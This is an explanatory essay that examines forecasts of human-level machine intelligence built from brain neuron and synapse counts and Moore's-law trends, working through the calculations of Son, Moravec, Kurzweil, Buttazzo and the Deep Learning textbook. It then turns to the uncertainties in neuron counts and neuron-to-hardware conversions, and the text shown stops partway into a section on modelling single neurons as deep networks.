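# Using Moore's Law and Neuron Counts to Predict Human-Level Machine Intelligence

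## The shape of the forecast

Since the 1970s, some engineers, computer scientists and investors have tried to predict when machines will match human intelligence by comparing computers with the brain. They estimate a quantity for the human brain, such as how many cells it has or how many operations it performs each second, and extend a trend in computer hardware, usually Moore's law, until the hardware reaches that number. They take the resulting year as a guide to when machines will be as capable as people. The roboticist Hans Moravec says in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first wrote up such an estimate in 1974. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the other classic forecasts of this kind.

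The simplest version comes from Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank. In its thirty-year vision, announced to shareholders in 2010, SoftBank estimated that the human cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) has about 30 billion cells, and used Moore's law to predict that a single chip would hold more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. Son said he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same year. He equated one transistor with one brain cell because a transistor is either on or off and, he said, so is a brain cell.

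### The terms

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and manufacturers etch billions of them onto a chip. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that this number keeps doubling, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) gives the usual version, a doubling every 24 months. Many people use the name loosely for any fall in the cost of computing. Kurzweil prefers to track price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, because it also reflects improvements in computer design that don't show up in a transistor count.

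A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites a count of about 86 billion neurons in an adult brain. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical spike travels down its output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with the past activity of the cells on either side. There are far more synapses than neurons. Kurzweil assumes a thousand connections per neuron, for a total of 100 trillion.

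A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a computer does per second. It is only a partial measure of a computer's performance because, as Carlsmith points out, even fast arithmetic circuits sit idle if the machine cannot store its data or move it around quickly enough.

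Human-level machine intelligence is the hardest of the terms to define. Carlsmith treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, so a machine matches the brain when it can do any cognitive task the brain can do. His examples include reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. His definition does not require consciousness. Other forecasters chose different targets. Kurzweil included musical talent, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion, while Moravec wrote of "human level robotic intelligence". The engineer Giorgio Buttazzo wanted to know when a computer might become self-aware. Because the targets differ, a date forecast for one does not apply to the others, even when the arithmetic is the same.

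### Three premises and a formula

The inference from brain size to a date needs three premises:

1. The brain has a size, R, in some measure of hardware.
2. Hardware grows at a known rate in that measure, and will keep growing until it reaches R.
3. Machines reach human-level ability at about the time their hardware reaches R.

Brain size and growth rate give a hardware date, the year in which the chosen hardware reaches R. An arrival date, the year in which machines match human intellectual ability, also requires the premise about ability. Son distinguished between the two dates, at least in his later speeches. Total Telecom (2017) reports that he predicted transistors would outnumber neurons by 2018 and computers would have an IQ of 10,000 in thirty years. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reports that he expected AI to exceed human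 intelligence within three decades.

Each of the three premises can fail while the other two hold, so each needs its own test. Neuroscience provides evidence about the size of the brain, and chip data provides evidence about the growth rate. The evidence for the step from hardware to ability is what AI systems have done with the hardware they had.

The hardware date itself takes one line:

$$\text{hardware date} = \text{present year} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{R}{\text{present hardware}}\right)$$

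The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. If R is eight times the present hardware, three doublings remain.

Slides from SoftBank (2015) compare 3 billion transistors on a chip in 2010 with 30 billion brain cells. Matching that count requires a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. At two years per doubling, that takes 6.6 years, which puts the hardware date in late 2016. SoftBank gives 2018, which implies a doubling every 2.4 years. But the same slides also show 3 quadrillion transistors in 2040, a millionfold rise in thirty years, which means a doubling every 18 months. The difference between these rates has little effect over the eight years to 2018, but at the slower rate the chip of 2040 would have about 17 trillion transistors, less than a hundredth of SoftBank's figure.

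### Which errors matter

Replacing the estimate of 30 billion neurons with Carlsmith's 86 billion almost triples the count and, at two years per doubling, moves the hardware date from late 2016 to late 2019. A tenfold error in R shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years at that rate. Forecasters have found this reassuring. Kurzweil writes that errors of orders of magnitude in the brain estimate shift his dates by only a few years. He assumed that computers doubled in speed roughly every year, which reduces the effect of a tenfold error to about 3.3 years. Son treated a slip of several years as within the margin of error.

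The forecast multiplies the doubling time by the logarithm of R, so the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in R but not of errors in the growth rate. The table gives the number of years until the hardware date for three sizes of gap.

| Doubling time | R is 10 times present hardware | R is 1,000 times | R is 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 20 years | 40 years |
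| 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years |

All three doubling times come from the literature. Eighteen months is a common version of Moore's law, two years is Kurzweil's version, and three years is his figure for computer speed per unit cost between 1910 and 1950. With a tenfold gap, choosing the slowest rate instead of the fastest delays the forecast date by five years. With a millionfold gap the delay is thirty years, and at a two-year doubling time, R would have to be wrong by a factor of about 30,000 to shift the date as much. So the longer the forecast, the more it depends on the growth rate. If growth stops short of R, there is no hardware date. Kurzweil expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019 and relied on some other technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to continue the trend.

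Buttazzo (2001), in *Artificial Consciousness*, offers a published case with both kinds of error in it. He fitted a line to the memory installed in typical personal computers since 1980 and got

$$\text{year} = 1966 + 4\log_{10}(\text{bytes})$$

This is the general formula with memory growing tenfold every four years, or doubling every 1.2 years. He estimated that simulating a brain takes 5 million gigabytes, which the equation gives for 2029. He assumed a trillion neurons, more than ten times the count that Carlsmith cites, but correcting this makes the date only about four years earlier. The growth rate caused a much larger error. For 2026, the equation predicts a million gigabytes of memory in an ordinary personal computer, while real ones have tens of gigabytes. Buttazzo (2008) repeated the equation in *Artificial consciousness*, with the same constants and the same date.

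The reassurance about R has two limits. First, the uncertainty can be much wider than tenfold. Carlsmith finds it plausible that anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and at two years per doubling the ends of that range are 27 years apart. Second, the date depends on which machine is chosen as "present hardware", so a forecast is incomplete unless it states a price. Carlsmith lists a single V100 graphics chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s for some $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer at about 4×10^17 for some $1 billion. Starting from the chip instead of the supercomputer adds 24 years. Moravec's dates moved partly because his brain estimates changed and partly because he went from assuming a government project costing billions to assuming a $1,000 personal computer.

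### What to count

Forecasters have measured the brain in at least four ways, and the choice can matter more than any error within one of them.

- Transistors per neuron is Son's measure. It needs only two counts, and it gives the earliest dates because it allots so little hardware to each cell. NVIDIA lists 336 billion transistors for its Rubin graphics processor of 2026, on two joined pieces of silicon, so this hardware date has passed even for a brain of 86 billion neurons. Allot one transistor to each of Kurzweil's 100 trillion synapses instead, and the same chip is about 300 times too small, which is another sixteen years at a two-year doubling.
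- Memory per synapse is Buttazzo's measure. He gave each synapse 4 bytes, enough to store one number for the strength of the connection, and added a margin for the states of the neurons. This measures what a brain can hold and leaves out how fast it works.
- Operations per second is the measure of Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith. Kurzweil, for instance, multiplied neurons by connections by the number of calculations each connection makes per second. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) puts Rubin at 5×10^16 operations per second, fifty times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough. That speed is for a low-precision number format, though, so the comparison is generous to the chip.
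- Units in an artificial neural network are the software counterpart of neurons. A unit is a simple function that combines its inputs into one output, and the adjustable strengths of the connections between units, called parameters, are the usual counterpart of synapses. Holloway's *Biological Inspirations for Deep Learning* compares networks of around a million units, about a honeybee's number of neurons, with the 100 billion or so in a human brain.

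Moore's law does not determine how fast the number of units in a network grows, because that number depends on what developers decide to build and how much they will spend on it. The other three measures, transistors, bytes and operations per second, are properties of a machine that someone can buy.

### What the date is supposed to mean

Suppose that R and the growth rate are both right. A forecaster can still mean three different things by the hardware date.

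The cautious version of the forecast is that human-level machines need brain-sized hardware, and so will not come before it exists. Kurzweil calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and Buttazzo says much the same about self-awareness. But measuring the brain does not support this claim. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and finds that the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks. The builder learns that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. Similarly, the brain is only one example of a system that does what brains do, and a machine built on other principles might need much less hardware. To get a lower limit, the forecaster must also assume that the brain is close to the most efficient design possible. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected this to hold for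 at least some tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate the point.

A much bolder claim is that brain-sized hardware is sufficient, and that ability will arrive along with it. SoftBank's 2010 text comes close to this, going straight from the number of transistors to computers that far exceed the capability of human brain cells. The objection is that hardware does nothing without software, and the right software may be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted this and gave further arguments for expecting the software to follow. A sound estimate for the brain shows only that R would be enough hardware for someone who already had the right program.

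The hardware date can still serve as a rough indicator, which is probably the most charitable way to read the classic forecasts. Moravec once argued that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". If he was right, researchers find the methods once they have machines fast enough to try them on, and human-level AI arrives some time after the hardware does. Son's forecast had a delay of about three decades, but we can't work out from transistor or cell counts whether the delay should be three years or a hundred.

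These readings also differ in what would refute them. A human-level machine running on much less than R would refute the claim that R is necessary, and brain-sized hardware that stayed well below human ability would refute the claim that R is sufficient. Neither result would refute the indicator reading unless the forecaster had said in advance how long a delay would count as a failure.

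## Four forecasts worked through

Moravec, Kurzweil, Buttazzo and a standard textbook on neural networks each estimated the brain's size and extended a trend until it reached that size. Coefficient Giving's *brain computation report* (Carlsmith's study, under its publisher's new name) calls the two main ways of estimating the size the mechanistic and functional methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts from a piece of the brain whose job machines can already do, estimates how much computation that job takes, and scales up to the whole brain. Kurzweil and Buttazzo began with very simple versions of the mechanistic method. Moravec tried the mechanistic method first, then based his best-known estimates on the functional one.

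### Moravec's count of switches

Looking back in 2004, Moravec put his first estimate, from 1974, at roughly a trillion (10^12) operations per second. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, shows how he did the sum. He measured brains and computers alike by how unpredictably they change state. If a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely, each move is worth log₂N bits. Dividing by the time t that a move takes gives what he called compute power:

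$$CP = \frac{\log_2 N}{t}$$

For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and each able to change about once a millisecond. Forty billion two-way switches have 2 to the power of 40 billion possible next states, so

$$CP = \frac{4\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}}{10^{-3}\ \text{seconds}} = 4\times10^{13}\ \text{bits per second}$$

Moravec's computer was the PDP-10, then the usual machine in AI laboratories. In a microsecond it could carry out one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second, which he cut to 8.5 million because many different sequences of instructions end in the same state. At that rate a brain equals 4.7 million PDP-10s, though Moravec called it "about a million". A PDP-10 ran roughly a million instructions per second, so a million of them would run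 10^12 instructions per second, which is probably the trillion he remembered in 2004.

Moravec admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable". He assumed that the brain does its processing with neurons and their connections and not with molecules inside the cells, that it uses its neurons efficiently, and that a neuron is simple enough to treat as a switch. A bigger weakness is that he counted every switch in the brain but only the instructions in the computer. By his own figures, a processor built from 100,000 devices that can each change state in 100 nanoseconds has a compute power of 10^12 bits per second if we count its devices the way he counted neurons. The brain's lead then shrinks from a factor of about a million to 40. Moravec agreed that much of the gap came from this, and replied that rewiring a machine for each new task would take far too much programming time. That is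 a fair reason to count instructions, but it means his number depends as much on the general-purpose computers of the 1970s as on brains.

Moravec also estimated the same gap from vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he assumed that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. On these figures, human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a million-pixel picture. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then divided by about ten, because a program can skip operations it doesn't need, and settled on 100,000. The argument had first appeared in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). His adviser, John McCarthy, replied to that version in *Comments on "The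 Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy asked for a larger reduction and doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power.

To get a date, Moravec plotted the price of a transistor, which had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected the new market for microprocessors to speed this up, with a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. He reckoned that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. The predicted thousandfold fall would cut that to $1 million in about ten years, or around 1986. At the historical rate, the same fall would take fifteen years, so the speed-up he predicted makes his date five years earlier.

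The starting price was optimistic too. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gives 1990 as the year when $1,000 bought a million instructions per second. However, his price was for a complete personal computer, while the 1976 figure was a bulk price for a processor and memory.

### Scaling up the retina

By the mid-1980s Moravec no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for AI, and he redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book, gives the new calculation, which starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and engineers had already written programs that, like the retina, detected spots, lines and motion, in their case in television pictures.

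1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports about ten results per second. That makes 10^7 results per second.
2. A vision program needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. The retina is therefore worth 10^9 instructions per second, about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.
3. The whole brain is worth 10,000 retinas, or 10^13 instructions per second.

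The third step is the shakiest. According to the article, the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but fills 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", exactly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and gave no further argument for it. In 2004 he remembered scaling up by neuron count, but that alone would have given 10^12, and volume alone would have given 10^14. That hundredfold range equals about thirteen years of progress if computing power doubles every two years.

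The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the same method in *Brain limits* and got a similar spread. He assumed that the retina refreshes its results 100 times a second instead of ten, which raises its total to 10^10 operations per second. He then scaled by neuron count alone, estimating that the brain has 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, or 100 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This gives 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain. Merkle noted the good agreement with Moravec, but his range is wide enough to agree with any of the three ratios Moravec could have used.

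The date in *After Life* comes from a chart of computing power per dollar since 1900. Moravec read from it a thousandfold improvement every twenty years, or a doubling every two years. A typical desktop computer had a millionth of the required power, so it needed a thousandfold improvement twice over, which would take forty years and put the date at 2029. He expected supercomputers to get there in "a little over twenty years", but a Cray 2 had a ten-thousandth of the required power, and closing that gap at his rate takes almost 27 years.

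He treated software as a separate problem with its own timetable. Robots would gradually acquire learning, imagination and a sense of other minds, while the conventional AI industry worked on reasoning. By about 2030 the robots would be ready for human-like intellect and the industry would have it for sale, though combining the two might take "many years". He therefore predicted that human-level hardware and human-level reasoning would arrive at almost the same time, but he argued for each date differently.

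### From neuron count to volume

Moravec's third estimate keeps the retina at 10^9 instructions per second, now written as 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), but changes the ratio of brain to retina. Moravec took a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, and multiplied to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

In the 2004 account, his stated reason was that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The same fact had been his reason for compromising in 1989, but he now scaled by volume alone. His figures are 10^9 instructions per second for the retina's 100 million neurons, or ten each, and 10^14 for the brain's 100 billion, or 1,000 each. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that an average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computing as a retinal neuron because it takes up a hundred times as much space.

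The volume ratio is also rough. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which puts its volume below 0.05 cubic centimetres. If its volume were exactly 0.05, the brain would be 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to reach 100,000, the retina would have to be less than a third of that size.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate. One was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess the machine was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the match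 supported his estimate. This is a weak test, because nobody had measured what fraction of a brain a grandmaster can apply to chess. The fraction would have been about a third with an estimate of 10^13 instructions per second and one in three hundred with an estimate of 10^15, and either might have seemed plausible too.

Moravec's other check uses memory. It appears both in the paper and in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a chapter of his book *Robot*. He supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so this total matches his figure of 100 million MIPS. But the one byte per synapse is a guess ("lets say one byte's worth", he writes). He also suggests that the ratio holds for computers because people configure them to respond on a human time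 scale.

Moravec acknowledged that a thousand instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses in that second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the job of an assembly of about a thousand neurons without copying the cells. He repeated the figure of 100 trillion in *ripples and puddles* and conceded that representing every neuron explicitly would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot".

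*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) bases its date on when the brain of a human-like machine would cost about $1,000, the price at which Moravec thought such machines would make economic sense. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He reported that personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, and that the doubling time had shrunk from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to one year in the 1990s.

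The gap was again a millionfold, or twenty doublings. Counting from 1997, the gap closes in 2017 if computer power doubles every year, in 2027 if it doubles every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubles every two years. Moravec forecast the 2020s, and "before 2030" for home computers. His estimate of the brain's computing power had gone up tenfold in ten years, but his date for the personal computer had barely moved because he had found a faster trend in computer power.

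Moravec expected machines to match human abilities later than he expected affordable hardware to match the brain. The paper compares human abilities to a landscape being flooded by rising computing power. Arithmetic is low ground, chess and theorem-proving are foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination are peaks. Moravec expected the peaks to be submerged "within another half century", or by about 2048, some twenty years after his date for brain-equivalent hardware costing $1,000.

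### Kurzweil's connections

Kurzweil's basic calculation has three factors. It appears in Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, and again in his 2001 essay:

$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons}\times10^{3}\ \text{connections each}\times200\ \text{calculations per second}=2\times10^{16}$$

His figure assumes that the brain calculates mostly in its connections and that all of them work at once. It is 200 times Moravec's final figure.

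In the column Kurzweil compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialised computer that simulated 128 million connections per second, which made it about 150 million times too slow. He then applied an unusually strong form of Moore's law, in which both the number of computing elements and the speed of each element double every 18 months. A machine whose elements all work in parallel would therefore become four times as powerful every 18 months, and about a thousand times as powerful in seven and a half years. At this rate the gap closes in about twenty years, in 2012. With a plain doubling every 18 months, it would close in about 2033. Kurzweil defended the faster rate by pointing out that Ricoh had just announced a successor twelve times as fast as its model of two years earlier. That is faster than his forecast required, but a single product upgrade is weak evidence that the rate would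 last twenty years.

Kurzweil gave memory a separate date, 2019. He wrote that the brain stores 10^14 values at its synapses and that computers would need 27 years to catch up. He did not say which machine he started from, but 27 years is eighteen doublings, so it must have held about 400 million values. Buttazzo's equation gives the typical personal computer of 1992 only about 3 million bytes.

In the 2001 essay a curve replaces the fixed doubling time. Kurzweil fitted it to the calculators and computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

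$$S = 10^{\,6\,\times\,3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11}$$

On this curve, the doubling time shortens from about 14 months in 2001 to about 11 months in 2023. Setting S to 2×10^16 and solving for the year gives late 2023, which matches the essay's prediction that $1,000 will buy the capacity of a human brain "around the year 2023". Elsewhere, it predicts that personal computers will reach that capacity by around 2020.

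Two of his qualifications affect the date. He calls his brain estimate "conservatively high", and his figures from 2000 onward assume hardware built for neural-network calculations, which he thought could do them at least a hundred times more cheaply than ordinary processors. He equated that difference with about six years of progress, so on ordinary processors the forecast would move towards the end of the 2020s.

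Four years later he lowered the estimate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives about 10^16 calculations per second for a "functional simulation" of all brain regions, which means reproducing what each region does without modelling its cells. For a simulation that does include the important behaviour of every neuron and connection, it gives

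$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons}\times10^{3}\ \text{connections}\times10^{2}\ \text{transactions per second}\times10^{3}\ \text{calculations per transaction}=10^{19}$$

The appendix uses the lower figure and again arrives at 2023. The curve is so steep that halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year, from late 2023 for 2×10^16 to late 2022 for 10^16. Even the detailed simulation, which needs a thousand times as much computing, would be affordable in 2031. The acceleration built into the curve affects the date more than the halving does. If computing had kept improving at its 2001 rate, 2×10^16 would have arrived in 2027.

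Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level AI, 2029, does not come from this formula, because it allows about six years after the hardware date for developing the software. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design. He had already cautioned in the 1992 column that hardware alone is not enough.

### Buttazzo's memory

Buttazzo considered it hazardous to offer even a rough date for machine self-awareness. Buttazzo (2000), in *Can a Machine Ever Become Self-aware?*, therefore looks only for a condition that a machine would have to meet first. If consciousness is a physical product of complex brains, he argued, then an artificial neural network has to be at least as complex as a human brain before it can become self-aware. He measured complexity by the memory needed to store the network:

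$$10^{12}\ \text{neurons}\times10^{3}\ \text{synapses each}\times4\ \text{bytes}=4\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

With his margin for the states of the neurons, the total doubles to 8×10^15 bytes, or 8 million gigabytes, and his equation for personal computers gives

$$\text{year}=1966+4\log_{10}(8\times10^{15})=2029.6$$

Buttazzo reported this as 2029 and remarked on the coincidence that the film *Terminator 2* features the same year. The smaller memory estimate in his 2001 version gives 2028.8, so the date did not change.

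A computer that met the condition would not "magically become self-aware", because progress also depended on theories of neural networks and of the biology of mind, and he thought it impossible to put dates on those. He anticipated the objections that personal computers are not the most powerful machines available, and that a network of computers or a set of hard disks could supply the memory sooner. He answered that such changes would bring the date forward by only a few years.

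Buttazzo rounded his inputs up, but someone who claims that self-awareness cannot come before a certain year should use the lowest defensible figures. With 86 billion neurons, the same thousand synapses each, Moravec's one byte per synapse and no added margin, his equation gives 2021, about eight years earlier. Kurzweil's estimate has the same fault. He used a "conservatively high" figure for the brain, which is cautious when estimating how much hardware would be enough, but he called that hardware necessary.

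### Units in a neural network

The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by the AI researchers Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, compares the number of units in artificial neural networks directly with the number of neurons in animals, without converting neurons into any quantity of hardware. Its chart includes twenty networks, from the perceptron, a simple learning machine of the late 1950s, to an image-recognition network of 2014. Networks have doubled in size about every 2.4 years since researchers introduced hidden units, which sit between a network's input and its output. The book concludes that, unless a new technology allows faster growth, networks will not have as many units as a human brain has neurons "until at least the 2050s".

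Going from about a million units in 2015 to the brain's 100 billion takes 16.6 doublings. At 2.4 years each, they take forty years, to 2055. If the number of units doubled every year instead, it would reach 100 billion in 2032.

This is the latest of the dates, mainly because 2.4 years is the longest doubling time any of these forecasters used. Goodfellow and his co-authors also claim the least, since they don't say that a network with 100 billion units would be as intelligent as a person. They evidently think size matters, though, because they find it unsurprising in retrospect that networks with fewer neurons than a leech failed at sophisticated problems. They also warn that a biological neuron may compute something more complicated than an artificial unit does, which would make the brain effectively larger than its neuron count suggests and the crossing later still.

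Artificial networks had been within a factor of ten of mammalian brains in connections per neuron for decades, and the book treats this number as a design choice that hardware no longer limits. Someone who extrapolated it instead of the number of neurons would have found that little further growth was needed to match the brain.

### The dates side by side

Moravec in 1998 and Kurzweil in 2001 both expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in the 2020s. Their agreement is mostly luck, because Kurzweil thought this would take 200 times as much computing power but also assumed faster growth. If we treat one instruction as one calculation, putting Moravec's 10^14 into Kurzweil's formula gives 2016. Using Kurzweil's 2×10^16 with the growth rate from *After Life* gives 2051. Buttazzo's forecast of 2029 doesn't support the other two either, since he was measuring memory and asking about self-awareness.

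In the table the growth rates appear as doubling times, worked out where necessary from the rates the forecasters gave.

| Forecast | Measure | Number for the brain | Doubling time | Hardware date | What the forecaster took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | State changes, in bits per second | 4×10^13, or about a million PDP-10s | 1 year | About 1986, for $1 million | Human equivalence comes within reach |
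| Moravec, 1989 | Instructions per second, from the retina | 10^13 | 2 years | About 2010 (supercomputer), 2029 (desktop) | Hardware for full intelligence, with software on a separate timetable |
| Moravec, 1998 | Instructions per second, from the retina by volume | 10^14 | 1 year, after 18 months in the 1980s | 2020s, for $1,000 | AI improves at the pace of its hardware, reaching the last human abilities by about 2048 |
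| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connection calculations per second | 2×10^16 | 9 months | 2012 (speed), 2019 (memory) | Capacity alone will not bring human-level intelligence |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connection calculations per second | 2×10^16 | 14 months, falling to 11 | 2023, for $1,000 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | Calculations per second, functional simulation | 10^16 | As in 2001 | 2023, for $1,000 | Hardware only, with human-level AI in 2029 |
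| Buttazzo, 2000 | Bytes of memory | 8×10^15 | 1.2 years | 2029, in a personal computer | Necessary but not sufficient for self-awareness |
| *Deep Learning*, 2016 | Units in a neural network | About 10^11 | 2.4 years | 2050s at the earliest | Equal in number of neurons, with no claim about intelligence |

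## Converting neurons and synapses into hardware

Kurzweil, Buttazzo and Son each multiplied a count of neurons or synapses by a conversion factor, which is the number of transistors, bytes or operations per second that a forecaster treats as equal to one neuron or synapse. Each conversion factor was a guess, and Son's was one transistor per brain cell. Neuroscientists know the counts to within about a factor of ten, but serious estimates of the conversion factor differ by a factor of a million or more, and better counting won't reduce that disagreement.

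### How many neurons and synapses

Published counts of the brain's neurons once ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, the number Buttazzo also used. Around 1991, 100 billion became the standard figure. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that no clear study supports that figure and that its roundness suggests a rough guess.

The newer figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues. They broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counted them in small samples. They had only four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71, with an average of 86.1 billion neurons and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely worked out how well four brains can pin down the average for everyone. The 95% confidence interval is

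$$86.1 \pm 3.18\times\frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}}\ \text{billion}$$

or about 73 to 99 billion. The multiplier of 3.18 would be close to 2 in a large sample. A second group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and got an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch. The women's brains were lighter and older, but Goriely doubts that this explains the gap, since the second-lightest of the five brains had the most neurons. His answer to whether we know the number is no.

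The difference between 61 and 99 billion neurons hardly matters for a hardware forecast. It amounts to 0.7 of a doubling, or 1.4 years at two years per doubling.

Which neurons the forecaster includes matters more. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, and most of these have comparatively few synapses. The 2024 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives about 16 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the cerebrum, and cites three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. A few people grow up without a cerebellum, and some reports describe little effect on their intelligence. So a forecaster who cares only about reasoning might leave the cerebellum out, which would remove 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass. Carlsmith includes it because he wants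 enough computing power for every task a brain can do, and some, such as neurosurgery, probably need the cerebellum.

Synapses are harder to count than neurons because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, visible only with an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates that Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron can count each synapse twice, because every synapse belongs to two cells. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper on storing a map of all the synapses, halves the product for this reason. Kurzweil's 100 trillion is at the bottom of the usual range. With a two-year doubling time, that tenfold range shifts the predicted date by 6.6 years, almost five times as much as the dispute over neuron counts.

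### A switch and a cell

Son equated a transistor with a brain cell on the grounds that both are either on or off. This is roughly true of a neuron's output, since a spike either happens or doesn't. (Some sensory neurons, for example, instead release their chemicals in graded amounts without spiking.) But the comparison leaves out what determines whether the cell fires.

A neuron receives signals at thousands of synapses, mostly on branches called dendrites, and fires if their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold. A single transistor can't do this. Even a crude imitation of a neuron needs circuits to store thousands of synaptic strengths, add up the active ones, and compare the sum with a threshold. One study that Carlsmith cites found that the strength of a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information, or about 26 distinguishable levels, compared with one bit for an on-off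 switch.

A neuron also changes with use. Its synapses strengthen and weaken over periods from a fraction of a second to years, and the cell can adjust how readily it fires. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, disappear and regrow elsewhere within two weeks. A chip's transistors are fixed in place, so it has to represent these changes by storing new numbers in memory, which takes still more transistors.

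All of this makes a neuron worth many transistors, but chips run much faster than neurons, which reduces the number of transistors needed. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the average is probably between once a second and once every ten seconds. The V100, a graphics chip, runs at about a billion cycles per second. A circuit that fast can simulate many neurons in turn. If each neuron needed an update every thousandth of a second, and each update took one cycle, a single circuit could simulate a million neurons.

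Whether the V100 or the brain comes out ahead depends on whether we count parts or events. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors, 1/5,000 of the lowest usual estimate of the brain's synapses. But those transistors together have 2×10^19 chances to switch each second, at least 20,000 times the 10^13 to 10^15 spikes that arrive at the brain's synapses each second. Neither comparison is much evidence of what the chip could do with the right program.

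### One neuron as a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried to measure how much more complicated a neuron is than an artificial unit. They used a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of cortical neuron. The model divides the cell's branches into many compartments, each with its own voltage. They fed random signals into the simulated cell's synapses, recorded its responses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict those responses from the same signals, millisecond by millisecond.

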